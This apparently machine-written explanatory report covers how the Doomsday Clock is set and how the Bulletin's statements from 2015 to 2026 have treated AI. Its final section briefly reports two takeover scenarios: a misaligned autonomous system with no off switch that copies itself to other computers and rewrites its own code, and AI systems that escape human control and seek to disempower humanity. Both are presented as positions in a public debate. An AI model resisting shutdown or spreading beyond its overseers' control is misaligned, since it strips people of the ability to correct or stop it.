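# Artificial intelligence in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock assessments

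## What the Doomsday Clock is and how it is set

The Doomsday Clock is a symbol of how close humanity is to a global catastrophe of its own making, expressed as the time left before midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit organization and magazine in Chicago, has maintained it since 1947, and a panel of experts reviews the time every year. On January 27, 2026, the panel moved the Clock to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been, and the next announcement is due in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

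In its first decades, the Bulletin used the Clock to warn only about nuclear weapons. It has since added climate change and newer technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), but it still publishes a single time for all these dangers.

### The magazine cover of June 1947

The Bulletin's founders had worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the US secretary of war a report that proposed demonstrating the bomb publicly in an uninhabited area instead of using it on people. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The appeal failed, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.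 In September, Rabinowitch, John Simpson, Hyman Goldsmith and other project scientists founded the Bulletin to discuss nuclear issues in public.

*It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' announcement, lists Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer first among the Bulletin's founders. The museum's account includes neither man. Einstein did form the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, with Oppenheimer as its first chair, but Rogers (2026), in *Doomsday Clock 2026*, dates that to December 1948, after the Clock had appeared.

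The Bulletin's first issues were mimeographed collections of articles. By 1947 the editors wanted more readers and a designed cover like those of popular magazines such as *Life*, but they had very little money. Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape painter married to a Manhattan Project physicist, agreed to design it without pay. The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* notes that she first considered using the symbol for uranium. But she had attended the scientists' meetings and wanted to convey their sense of urgency, so she drew the last quarter of a clock face, with the hands approaching twelve. One person quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History always thought the idea came from Cinderella, where something will happen at midnight if you aren't careful.

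Langsdorf put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because of how they looked on the page. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* quotes her explanation, "It suited my eye," and the Bulletin calls the design purely aesthetic. Later settings are therefore adjustments to a starting point that was not based on an estimate of risk.

### What midnight stands for

In 1947, midnight meant nuclear war. The design combined an old image of apocalypse with the countdown to an explosion, and readers needed no further definition. The Bulletin has never defined midnight by a number, such as a death toll or a share of the world's economy destroyed, and the people who speak for it describe midnight in different ways.

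Rogers quotes Rachel Bronson, a former president and chief executive of the Bulletin, describing midnight as a nuclear exchange or a climate catastrophe "that's wiped out humanity". John Mecklin, who was about to retire as the Bulletin's editor in chief, gave a lower threshold in an interview for Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026). He said that a technology belongs among the Bulletin's concerns once it could threaten civilization, even if it could not make humans extinct. A few people might survive a nuclear war, he said, but nothing like the present way of life would.

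Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who chairs the panel that sets the Clock, has offered an even wider range. In a podcast, Frazier, Holz and Patja's *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* (2024), he counted as existential risks everything from the deaths of perhaps hundreds of millions of people and a partial collapse of society to human extinction. He was describing the approach of a research laboratory at the University of Chicago, not defining midnight. A war that killed half a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would fall within Holz's range but well short of Bronson's description.

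Bronson has conceded that the image of midnight is harder to apply to climate change. Warming lacks the clear before and after of a nuclear exchange. In the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, Bronson answers that the climate has tipping points, and that the world may pass one years before anyone feels the effects and may be unable to recover afterward. On that reading, midnight is when the damage becomes irreversible, and it may pass unnoticed.

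### From one editor to a board

For the Clock's first 26 years, Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, alone decided whether to move the hand. He was a leader in the international disarmament movement, and he based his decisions on constant conversations with scientists and policy experts in many countries. He then explained his reasons in the magazine. He first moved the hand in 1949, from seven minutes to midnight to three, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and he moved it six more times before his death in 1973. Rabinowitch later wrote that he meant the Clock to register basic changes in a constant danger, not every rise and fall in international tension.

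Bronson told The Walrus that after 1973 responsibility for setting the Clock moved to the Science and Security Board, which sets it today. But that board did not yet exist under its present name. The organization had had a Board of Directors since 1945, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* explains that a vote in 2008 divided it into a Governing Board and the Science and Security Board. The settings between 1974 and 2007, including the most hopeful one in 1991, presumably came from the older body.

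The Bulletin lists six duties for its Science and Security Board, the first of which is setting the Doomsday Clock each year. Board members also speak for the organization in the press, advise the magazine's editors, brief the Bulletin's leadership on man-made threats, and look for new contributors and new board members.

### The yearly decision

The board has 18 members and meets twice a year to discuss events, policies and trends. It decides at its November meeting whether the time should change, according to WTTW News' *Doomsday Clock Moves 20 Seconds Closer to Midnight*, a report on the 2020 setting. Members also consult colleagues in their own fields.

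The people who set the Clock judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years, Bronson told The Walrus. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), which reprints an interview from 2021, Bronson said the Bulletin asks specialists to do something "very, very uncomfortable" by setting aside all nuance and saying whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. Bronson volunteered that nuclear risk, climate change, AI and laboratory security have little in common, and that an expert on one may know almost nothing about another. The Bulletin therefore brings the experts together to debate the question.

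The Science and Security Board sets the Clock after consulting the Board of Sponsors, which Einstein formed and which now includes eight Nobel laureates. The announcement follows in late January.

The Bulletin can also move the hands at other times of year. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the board left the Clock at 100 seconds because, according to Bronson, it had already accounted for the rising tension in its previous decision. The following January it moved the Clock to 90 seconds, largely because of the war.

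The board does not use a formula to set the Clock. Bronson said that it does not feed data into computers to produce a number, though many of its members do that in their own research. Mecklin told Salon that the Clock is a metaphor and "not a scientific calculation". The online magazine Inverse compared the setting to asking someone how they feel on a scale from 1 to 10. The 85-second setting therefore cannot be converted into a percentage chance of disaster, and halving the time would not mean that the risk had doubled.

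Bronson's "worse than last year" also explains only why the hand moves forward, not why it moved ten seconds in 2023, one second in 2025 and four in 2026. Readers need the board's accompanying statement to interpret the size of a move. In 2025, the board said that because the world was already so close to the precipice, even a one-second move was a sign of extreme danger.

### The Clock statement and the main settings

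The board publishes a Clock statement with each setting. The 2026 edition has a main statement of a few pages and longer sections on particular threats. The main statement opens with the board's overall judgment that leadership has failed among the major powers, followed by the new time. It then covers the dangers from nuclear weapons, climate change, the life sciences and AI, in that order. Next it discusses the rise of nationalistic autocracy, which the board does not consider an existential threat in itself but blames for making the other dangers harder to reverse. The statement then lists four sets of actions that governments could take and closes with an appeal.

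The longer sections cover nuclear weapons, climate change, biological events and "disruptive technologies", the Bulletin's heading for new technologies that may endanger humanity, such as AI. They are available on the same web page and in a complete PDF. Because AI also has uses in weapons and biology, the board discusses it under several headings, so readers looking for its view of AI need to read more than one section.

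Some editions have further parts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) begins with a separate letter in which the president and chief executive wrote that nuclear danger took "center stage" that year. Such remarks are useful because the time on the Clock does not show which threat moved it.

The Bulletin releases the statement at a news conference. In January 2026 three board members unveiled the new time in Washington, and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa joined as a guest speaker. The Bulletin also keeps a physical clock at its Chicago office.

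By the end of 2026, the Bulletin had moved the clock's hands 27 times, 19 toward midnight and 8 away. The settings below are the most relevant to the rest of this report, with the main reasons the Bulletin gave for each.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance; Langsdorf's choice of layout |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
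| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; treaty on deep cuts to nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test, fears about Iran; climate change counted for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Breakdown of order among nuclear powers; inaction on climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, both compounded by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
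| 2025 | 89 seconds | Failure of leaders to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive great-power rivalry; collapse of international cooperation |

In some years missing from the table, the Clock did not move. The board left it unchanged in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024. It last moved the hand away from midnight in 2010, to six minutes. From 2015 to 2026 it moved the hand seven times, always toward midnight. Rabinowitch made the same number of moves in 26 years. The board switched from minutes to seconds in 2020, when the remaining time had become too short to give in whole minutes.

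### What the Bulletin wants the Clock to do

The Bulletin presents the Clock as a way to get attention and then action. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president and chief executive, called it a metaphor for the amount of danger and "a call to action" in the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Rogers reports that, according to the Bulletin, the Clock is meant to start conversations about difficult scientific subjects, not to measure existential threats definitively. Bronson argued that the Clock is useful because it is simple, while science can be intimidating.

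Mecklin defended the Clock on the same ground. He estimated that the Clock's message about existential risk reaches somewhere between the high tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of people, and argued that critics who call it a gimmick have no alternative that reaches as many. His argument is about the size of the audience and would hold even if 85 seconds was the wrong setting.

The public discussion that the Clock prompts is meant to put pressure on governments. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin asks the United States and Russia to resume talks on limiting their arsenals. It asks those two countries and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their militaries, particularly in nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on, orders and prevents the use of nuclear weapons. The Bulletin also urges citizens to insist that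 their leaders act. Robert Rosner, a former chair of the board, has compared the Clock to the canary in a coal mine, which was there to get the miners out in time.

The Bulletin distinguished this kind of warning from a forecast when it first moved the Clock in 1949. It told readers that it was not advising Americans to expect bombs within a month or a year, but that they had "reason to be deeply alarmed and to be prepared for grave decisions". Its representatives have not always maintained this distinction. In the Esquire interview, Bronson said that the Clock "represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe", and the 2026 statement describes it as an indicator of the world's vulnerability. Both descriptions can lead people to read the time as a measurement, although the procedure for setting it was never designed to produce one.

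## How climate change and new technologies were added to the Clock

In January 2007 the Bulletin began considering climate change when setting the Clock, and its later Clock statements also covered biotechnology, cyberattacks, disinformation and AI. The Bulletin could add these threats because it had come to see nuclear weapons as one of the ways people might destroy their civilization with technology they had built and failed to control.

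### Dangers that people create

Concern about threats beyond nuclear weapons predates the 2007 decision. Mecklin (2018) quotes a 1970 article in which Rabinowitch, the Clock's first keeper, called the problems of the nuclear bomb "but one aspect of a broader and more complex challenge" that science and technology posed to humanity. In the *Bulletin*'s *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), Bronson cited Rabinowitch's phrase "Pandora's box of modern science" and argued that the founders would not have been surprised by the longer list of threats.

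Bronson explained the reasoning more fully in an essay for Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication. Bronson wrote that the Clock could have stood for how close humanity was to nuclear annihilation or how close it was to destroying itself "with technologies of its own making". In 1947 the Bulletin didn't have to choose between these meanings, because only nuclear weapons could destroy humanity. When a second technology seemed capable of comparable damage, the Bulletin's directors chose the broader one.

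The cause of a danger matters to the Clock as well as its size. An asteroid could end civilization, but it would not belong on the Clock because nobody would have made it. The Bulletin focuses on human causes partly because people have some hope of controlling what they have made. In its 2018 statement, the Bulletin warned about "the implements of apocalypse" and claimed that humanity could also invent the means to control and eventually eliminate them. In *A new abnormal* (2019), the Bulletin's board cited as a precedent that American and Soviet leaders had made nuclear war much less likely around the end of the Cold War, and that the Clock's hand had moved far from midnight.

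The board has not applied the rule strictly. Its 2019 list of biological hazards includes the emergence of deadly, fast-spreading diseases, which can arise without a laboratory or weapon. If these diseases count because people can make an outbreak worse by preparing badly, many natural disasters would count too.

### What a threat needs in order to count

The Clock statements give reasons for counting particular threats but do not list conditions that every threat must meet, so any test has to be inferred from the cases. Human activity has to cause the danger, and human institutions have to be capable of reducing it. The possible harm has to be large enough to wreck civilization, the threshold Mecklin described to Salon. Timing also seems to matter, because the board has repeatedly written about technologies that might one day cause harm on that scale but has not used them to explain the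 time on the Clock.

The Bulletin can follow a danger for years before factoring it into the Clock. According to Bronson's essay, contributors to the magazine were raising the alarm about human changes to the atmosphere by the early 1960s. In 1978 the magazine ran a cover story titled "Is Mankind Warming the Earth?" and answered the question with an "unqualified yes". The Bulletin did not factor climate change into the Clock until 2007.

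A threat can count in the board's assessment without moving the hand every year. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board weighed the new Paris climate agreement against the inadequate pledges behind it and found "no climate-related justification for a change". Climate change was still one of the two dangers the board called existential, but it had not, on balance, improved or worsened enough to affect that year's decision.

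Some non-nuclear issues had influenced the Clock's settings before 2007. AFP's *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007) lists among the past reasons shrinking development funds in 1968, a widening gulf between rich and poor nations in 1980, and the repression of human rights in 1981. In 2002 the Bulletin cited terrorists' efforts to acquire biological as well as nuclear weapons. Most of these made nuclear war more likely by making the world more violent or unstable. Climate change, by contrast, could cause a catastrophe without the use of nuclear weapons.

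### The decision of 2007

In January 2007 the Bulletin's directors moved the hand from seven minutes to midnight to five, announcing the change simultaneously in Washington and London. At the start of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *5 minutes to midnight* (2007), they described a "second nuclear age" in which North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, Iran had nuclear ambitions, and the United States and Russia still held about 26,000 of the world's 27,000 warheads. They then turned to other human-made threats and concluded that the dangers of climate change were "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons, later calling global warming a threat to civilization "second only to nuclear weapons".

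*Doomsday draws two minutes closer* (Brumfiel, 2007) reported that the other candidates the directors considered included bioterrorism and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. In Bentley's BBC report *Climate Resets 'Doomsday Clock'* (2007), Kennette Benedict, then the Bulletin's executive director, said the group asked which technologies besides nuclear weapons could do comparable damage to the planet and "quickly came to carbon-emitting technologies". The published statement gives the result of this review but does not show how each candidate compared with nuclear war, so readers cannot see how far short the others fell.

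The directors cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, which had attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to human activities. They noted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was at its highest level in 650,000 years. They expected climate change to cause drastic harm over the next three to four decades to the habitats that societies depend on, and possibly wars over farmland and water.

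Some of the directors' figures only weakly support the phrase "nearly as dire." They wrote that continuing as before would warm the world by 2.8 degrees Celsius by the end of the century and raise the sea by about 80 feet. The United States would then lose most of its East Coast cities, and 400 million people in China and India would have to leave their homes. But ice sheets melt far too slowly to raise the sea that much within a century, so those losses would come much later than the wording suggests. The statement also cites an estimate by the British economist Nicholas Stern that climate disruption could cost up to 5 percent of the world's economic output each year, which would be an enormous loss but would not ruin the world. As for nuclear weapons, the directors wrote that 50 modern warheads could kill 200 million people and that the United States and Russia could launch major strikes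 within minutes.

The proposals at the end of the statement were even more lopsided, with all ten concerning nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or nuclear power. Climate change comes up only as a reason to think carefully about building more reactors. Earlier in the text, the directors had suggested ways to cut emissions, such as efficiency standards and support for solar and wind power. But although climate change was now part of the Clock, they treated it as the lesser of the two threats and closed by asking leaders and the public to put nuclear weapons at the top of their agendas.

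The directors' statement explaining the Clock's setting does not discuss the life sciences. Bentley reported that their assessment had included genetic modification and synthetic biology, which is the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones, but as a less immediate threat. In the announcement that AFP carried the same week, Martin Rees, the British astronomer and a member of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, said that new life-science technologies, like climate change, had "the potential to end civilization as we know it". The directors probably left these technologies out of their statement because they considered the danger less immediate.

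### Is climate change in the same class as nuclear war?

In Bentley's account, the directors justified the change by arguing that nuclear arsenals and a runaway greenhouse effect both came from technology that had slipped out of human control, and that people could regain control of both. Benedict admitted that nobody had yet worked out how, but said that "the potential is within our institutions and our imaginations".

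Bentley noted that some scientists, including climate scientists, might reject the comparison with nuclear war. Michael Oppenheimer, a geoscientist at Princeton University, thought the relative size of the two threats was "beside the point". To him, it mattered that an organization with 60 years' experience of warning about nuclear weapons now thought climate change deserved the same level of attention. This is a sound enough reason for the Bulletin to campaign on climate change, but it does less to justify a shared clock, because the directors had themselves compared the size of the threats when they wrote "nearly as dire".

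Tristin Hopper attacked that claim in *Why the Doomsday Clock is an idiotic indicator the world's media should ignore* (2018), published in Canada's *National Post*. Hopper accepted that climate change was very worrying, but argued that it was a far smaller threat than total nuclear destruction. The objection clearly has force, because a nuclear war could destroy civilization in minutes, while warming does its damage over decades, during which people can adapt or cut emissions. Gizmodo made the related complaint that climate change lacks the single moment of disaster that midnight implies, and Bronson has conceded this difficulty.

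In the Peace Policy essay, Bronson acknowledged that including climate change remained one of the Bulletin's most controversial decisions and had confused some people. Bronson also conceded the difference in time scale but drew a different lesson from it. Climate damage comes in degrees, and rising seas were already destroying low-lying communities in the Solomon Islands, while a nuclear exchange would probably be faster and more widespread. Both dangers also require governments to act together and citizens to hold them to account. Bronson argued that the combined setting was meant to show whether humanity is at greater risk than before, and that by the early twenty-first century nobody could judge this while ignoring the climate.

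The loss of an island is a catastrophe for the people who live there, but the Clock is about global catastrophe, so such a loss cannot show that warming is nearly as dangerous as nuclear war. The need for international cooperation does not show this either, because many problems that require it do not threaten civilization. Bronson's last argument is the strongest. If the Clock measures how close people are to ruining their world with their own technology, leaving out a serious contributor would make it inaccurate, even if that contributor is much smaller than nuclear war. Hopper's objection is therefore stronger against the phrase "nearly as dire" than against including climate change at all.

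MetaFilter's *Unwind the Doomsday Clock?* (2023) quotes an article in which Raymond Pierrehumbert, a University of Oxford physicist and one of the board's climate scientists, suggested that warming might count as midnight if it made the world uninhabitable for about half of humanity. The article added that the world was not on track for nearly that much warming, although Pierrehumbert noted that the risk never quite disappears while fossil fuel remains to be burned. By this standard, Hopper is right about the likely course of climate change, and the board's case depends on the unlikely extremes and on the harm that warming does to a world already armed with nuclear weapons.

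The Bulletin has since given climate change a larger share of its work. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that it now devotes equal attention to the climate crisis, including when it sets the Clock. In 2018, however, when Hopper was writing, nuclear weapons were the main focus and climate played "an important part", according to Yehle's (2018) introduction to *Q&A*, an interview with Sivan Kartha, a board member who works on climate policy.

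The 2007 decision set a precedent for later technologies, because a danger no longer had to resemble a nuclear attack to count. Like the danger from AI, it could build up over decades, have no single moment of disaster and remain open to dispute about how bad it would get.

### From killer robots to artificial intelligence

The board next moved the hand in January 2010, back to six minutes, and still explained the move in terms of two threats, nuclear weapons and climate change. It cited a more "hopeful state of world affairs" on both, according to Physics Today's *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010). *Averting the Risk of Nuclear Annihilation (For Now)* (Burke, 2010), an account published by the New York Academy of Sciences, which hosted the ceremony, added biotechnology as a third threat, though the board had not given it as a reason for the move.

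Mecklin (2014), in the Bulletin's announcement that the hand would stay at five minutes to midnight, reported the board's concern about many emerging technological dangers, "including cyber weapons and killer robots". "Killer robots" is a popular name for weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human decision, which would require some form of AI. The announcement placed these dangers "beyond the threats of nuclear weapons and climate change". It also applied the 2007 argument about control to technology in general: "We can manage our technology, or become victims of it."

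The board seems to have first named AI in its Clock assessments in January 2015, when it moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. SYNENERGENE, a European project on synthetic biology, reported that the board had cited synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, alongside climate change and nuclear weapons, as reasons the world was close to catastrophe. But the board's stated grounds for the move were narrower. The sentence that PBS (2015) quoted from the announcement names unchecked climate change, the modernization of nuclear weapons and "outsized nuclear weapons arsenals", and no other technology. SYNENERGENE had confused the dangers the board discussed with those it gave as reasons for moving the hand.

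The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Three minutes and counting* (2015) includes an editor's note describing the Clock. The note lists "new technologies emerging in other domains" alongside nuclear weapons and climate change as possible sources of catastrophe. The same note headed the statements of 2016 to 2019. A reader who saw only this note would assume that new technologies had equal standing with the other two.

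In its 2016 statement, the board reserved the word "existential" for nuclear weapons and climate change, and stressed that it meant exactly that, a threat to the very existence of civilization. It wrote that advances in biotechnology, in the cyber realm and in AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", all had "the potential to create global-scale risk". It worried that science was moving faster than society's ability to control dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The Bulletin repeated its advice from the year before to strengthen the institutions that regulate new technologies and to create new forums for areas that had received little oversight.

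In December, *Emerging tech in 2016* (Ivers, 2016) looked back on a year in which the Bulletin had expanded its coverage of AI, cybersecurity and automated warfare. Ivers wrote that the existential threat from nuclear weapons and global warming was easy to see, and that the Bulletin had been trying to find out whether any new technologies presented "the same kind of danger".

### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

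A month later, the board answered cautiously in its 2017 statement, writing that the growing potential of "autonomous machine systems" opened up "a new set of risks that require thoughtful management". Its first example, efficient self-driving cars, was benign. But it warned that without good governance, including appropriate regulation, these threats "could emerge in coming decades as existential", which it defined as "dangerous to the whole of humanity or to modern civilization as we know it".

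The board warned only that this danger "could" emerge, decades later, if governments failed to regulate. It also said little about how an autonomous machine might endanger everyone. The only harmful use it described was weapons that make "kill" decisions without human input or supervision, which it called particularly worrisome. Such weapons could kill a great many people, but the board did not explain how they would threaten a whole civilization.

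The board ended the section by writing that the new technologies posed potentially existential threats, though these were "limited at the current time", and that the world needed to monitor the threats and, as far as possible, anticipate them. Bronson wrote in the statement's introduction that innovations in biology, AI and the cyber realm might one day pose challenges similar to those of nuclear weapons and climate change, and that the board "tends to them with a watchful eye".

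Hacking did contribute to the board's decision that year to move the hand to two and a half minutes. The board concluded that Russia's apparent use of hacking and deception to disrupt the American presidential election had made the world more dangerous by casting doubt on American democracy and Russian intentions. This harm was political and had already happened, whereas the harm from autonomous machines was still a forecast, which is some evidence that timing mattered in the board's judgments. The decision also suggests that a technology can affect the setting by weakening the institutions that deal with nuclear weapons and climate change, even if nobody thinks it could destroy civilization directly.

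The Bulletin quoted the 2017 watch-list passage in full in its 2018 statement and said the warning still held because the pace of technological change had, if anything, increased. The board now went beyond monitoring and asked world leaders to find better collective ways to manage new technology, encourage its good uses, and discover and counter its bad ones.

The board's examples had also become more immediate. It wrote that autonomous weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision were under development and "already pose potential global security risks". It said the same of the hacking of the "Internet of Things", the billions of ordinary devices and control systems connected to the internet, and of the misuse of synthetic biology, including the gene-editing tool Crispr. The phrase "already pose potential" leaves unclear whether the risks existed in 2018 or were still to come.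 The board added that the risks could expand without strong public institutions.

Although the board was concerned about autonomous weapons, it did not use the words "artificial intelligence" in the technology section of either statement. It discussed particular machines and what they might do, and in 2018 it devoted most of the section to information technology: disinformation, election interference, and the slowness of companies such as Facebook and Google to prevent misuse of their services. The board still treated AI as a component of weapons rather than a subject of its own.

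### From "emerging" to "disruptive"

The board's technology section, which had appeared under "emerging technologies" in 2017 and 2018, was headed "The threat of information warfare and other disruptive technologies" in 2019. The 2019 statement does not explain the new word, but the contents of the section suggest a reason. The board was now writing chiefly about social media and propaganda, which were already established and doing harm, while "emerging" implies that a technology is still developing and that its dangers lie mostly ahead. "Disruptive" refers to a technology's effects, so it can cover mature technologies as well as new ones.

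The board devoted most of the section to information warfare. It acknowledged that governments had always used propaganda, but said the internet had increased the volume and speed of information so much that the difference was now one of kind. Anyone could now send false messages cheaply to huge audiences or tailor them to small groups. The board thought this could destroy the reasoned debate that societies need to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change. It still counted only "two simultaneous existential threats" and said information warfare made both worse.

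AI received its own paragraph. The Bulletin wrote that "machine intelligence" was advancing at "a rapid and largely unmanaged pace", and that the board was still particularly concerned about the use of AI in weapons that kill without human supervision. It added that AI research reached into a wide range of human activities and would have growing military, economic and social effects in the coming decades. It called for an international system to maximize the benefits and reduce the harm. The scope was broader and the language milder than in 2017. The board no longer suggested that autonomous machines might become an existential threat, but it had not withdrawn the suggestion.

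The rest of the section dealt with biology and cyber sabotage. A scientist in China had edited human genomes in 2018, which the board took as a sign that institutions were too weak to restrain genetic research. The board also warned that an attack on the networks that run financial and power systems might do enough damage to provoke a military response, "potentially involving nuclear weapons". This gave cyberattacks a clearer connection to midnight than AI had at the time, because the board explained how they could lead to nuclear war, a danger the Clock had always covered.

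After that, technology became more prominent in the explanations for the Clock's settings. Medill Reports (2020), a news service run by journalism students at Northwestern University, attributed the January 2020 move to the threats of nuclear disaster, climate change and disruptive technologies. This simplifies the board's own account, in which information warfare made the nuclear and climate threats worse.

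Bronson defended the distinction the following year, when the board left the Clock unchanged. MediaPost's *Doctoring Doom* reported that the board treated disinformation as a "threat multiplier", which makes other dangers more likely or harder to deal with, rather than as a fundamental threat. MediaPost's commentator thought this too cautious and argued that if false information made every other existential threat worse, the Bulletin should probably give media a place of their own on the list. Hopper had wanted the Clock to cover less, but both critics were asking the board to define exactly what counted as a threat.

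In January 2023, the board gave the war in Ukraine as the main reason for its Clock setting. Its lesser reasons included the breakdown of the global norms and institutions meant to reduce the risks from advancing technologies and from biological threats such as COVID-19. The board had made similar complaints about governance since at least 2015, and this one did not single out AI.

Then AI moved to the front of the technology section. ChatGPT and other text generators had become widely known during 2023, and the Bulletin's board called the advance of generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology in *A moment of historic danger* (2024). The section was still headed "AI and other disruptive technologies to watch". In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology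 and "other apocalyptic dangers".

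## Whether the statements treat AI as an existential threat in itself

In its statements from 2024 to 2026, the board never wrote that AI is an existential threat in itself. It raised the possibility in 2024 and 2025 and gave reasons to doubt it. In 2026 it listed AI among apocalyptic dangers but did not return to the question. Its main reason for doubt was that AI cannot physically hurt anyone unless a machine or a person acts for it. That is true, but it is much weaker evidence against an existential threat than the board's wording suggests.

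### The wording of 2024, 2025 and 2026

In January 2024, the Bulletin wrote that text generators such as GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had led "some respected experts" to worry about existential risks from further rapid advances. It called this point "highly contested" and added that other experts thought such risks were highly speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. The board did not say which experts it found more convincing.

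In the statement's next paragraph, the board leaned toward the doubters, arguing that AI must be linked to a device that can change the physical world before it can pose a physical threat. Connecting the "metaphorical nuclear launch button" to ChatGPT would certainly endanger humanity, it wrote, but the existential threat "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". As a real example of such a link, the board cited a laboratory run by robots that had used the output of language models to create new materials. It concluded that "bad human decisions" to put AI in control of important physical systems could pose existential threats.

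The shorter main statement warned that decisions to put AI in control of such systems, particularly nuclear weapons, could pose "a direct existential threat to humanity", as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. This is consistent with the longer text, since in both the threat comes from a decision. But someone who read only the main statement would have seen AI linked to a "direct existential threat" without the board's explanation that the threat would not come from AI.

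In the Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025), the board wrote that the potential for large language models to be an existential threat "on its own is highly speculative". In 2024 it had attributed the words "highly speculative" to one group of experts, but here it gave that judgment as its own. It left out the earlier complaint that talk of existential risk is a distraction, and it predicted that "the potential dangers, existential or otherwise, will increase" as companies release succeeding generations of these models.

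So the board expressed more open skepticism and more worry in the same sentence. The two are compatible, because "speculative" describes how little evidence there is for a danger, and that danger can still be growing. But as worded, the board's view depended on how capable the models are, and its only example was still GPT-4, which was almost two years old by then.

In 2025 the board also dropped its references to the launch button and the robot laboratory. It broadened its condition for AI to pose a threat in the physical world, saying that AI had to be connected to a device "or to decisions that humans make about that world".

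In January 2026, the Bulletin dropped both the doubt and the argument about links from its technology section. It wrote instead that people were using language models in critical processes even though the models tend to "hallucinate", or produce false statements, and that this had led to significant public debate about "potential risks". The section does not use the word "existential".

In that year's main statement, the Bulletin included AI in its list of apocalyptic dangers and, in the next sentence, called them all "these existential risks". AI is the only item on the list that the board called a "potential" threat. The Bulletin therefore grouped AI with the existential dangers, but more tentatively than the others, and did not explain in the statement why AI was on the list.

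The board was more careful with other dangers in the same text. It ruled out autocracy as an existential threat in itself, and it reported scientists' warning about a "potentially existential threat to all life on Earth" from mirror life, cells built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. Nobody has made such a cell yet, but the board described step by step how one might escape the normal controls on growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill people, animals and plants. The board was evidently willing to discuss a wholly future existential danger, but it offered no comparable account for AI.

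The board did not explain why it stopped asking whether AI is an existential threat in itself. Members may have disagreed, or they may have preferred to write about uses of AI that governments can regulate now. The omission in 2026 therefore does not show whether the board still held the doubt it expressed in 2025.

### The dispute behind "highly contested"

The phrase "highly contested" referred to a public argument that had peaked in mid-2023. In late May that year, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement in which it asked the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*.

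Many of the researchers who fear extinction worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals different from those its developers or users intended. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, described such a scenario to Daniel Holz, the board's chair, in February 2026. In it, a company or a lone researcher builds a system that can work for long periods without instructions, but forgets to include a way of switching it off. The system spreads to other computers. It may also rewrite its own code, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that the new version keeps the same goals. The outcome then depends on those goals. The scenario doesn't require anyone to want a disaster or to put the system in charge of anything dangerous.

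The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a large expert group, reported in October 2026 that two of the 17 threats it examined could cause human extinction this century: nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission discussed several malicious uses and then a "final pathway", in which people lose control of AI systems that come to seek to disempower or eliminate humanity as a step toward some other goal. An accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* described the likelihood of both dangers as low.

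On the other side, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from what their companies were doing, such as taking data, wasting energy and polluting the world's information. The Columbia Journalism Review, which quoted Bender, noted that the extinction statement was short because its signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Other critics said exploited labor and biased algorithms deserved the attention instead. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) argued in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that AI endangers people's understanding of themselves, not their survival.

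The complaint about distraction is about what people should focus on. It could be correct even if the risk of extinction were real, so it does not show that the risk is small. Bender's suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, but it applies less to people who do not profit from selling AI. The lack of agreement on how the disaster would unfold is a better reason for doubt. It lowers the confidence anyone can place in a particular scenario, although experts can also disagree about how a real danger would unfold.

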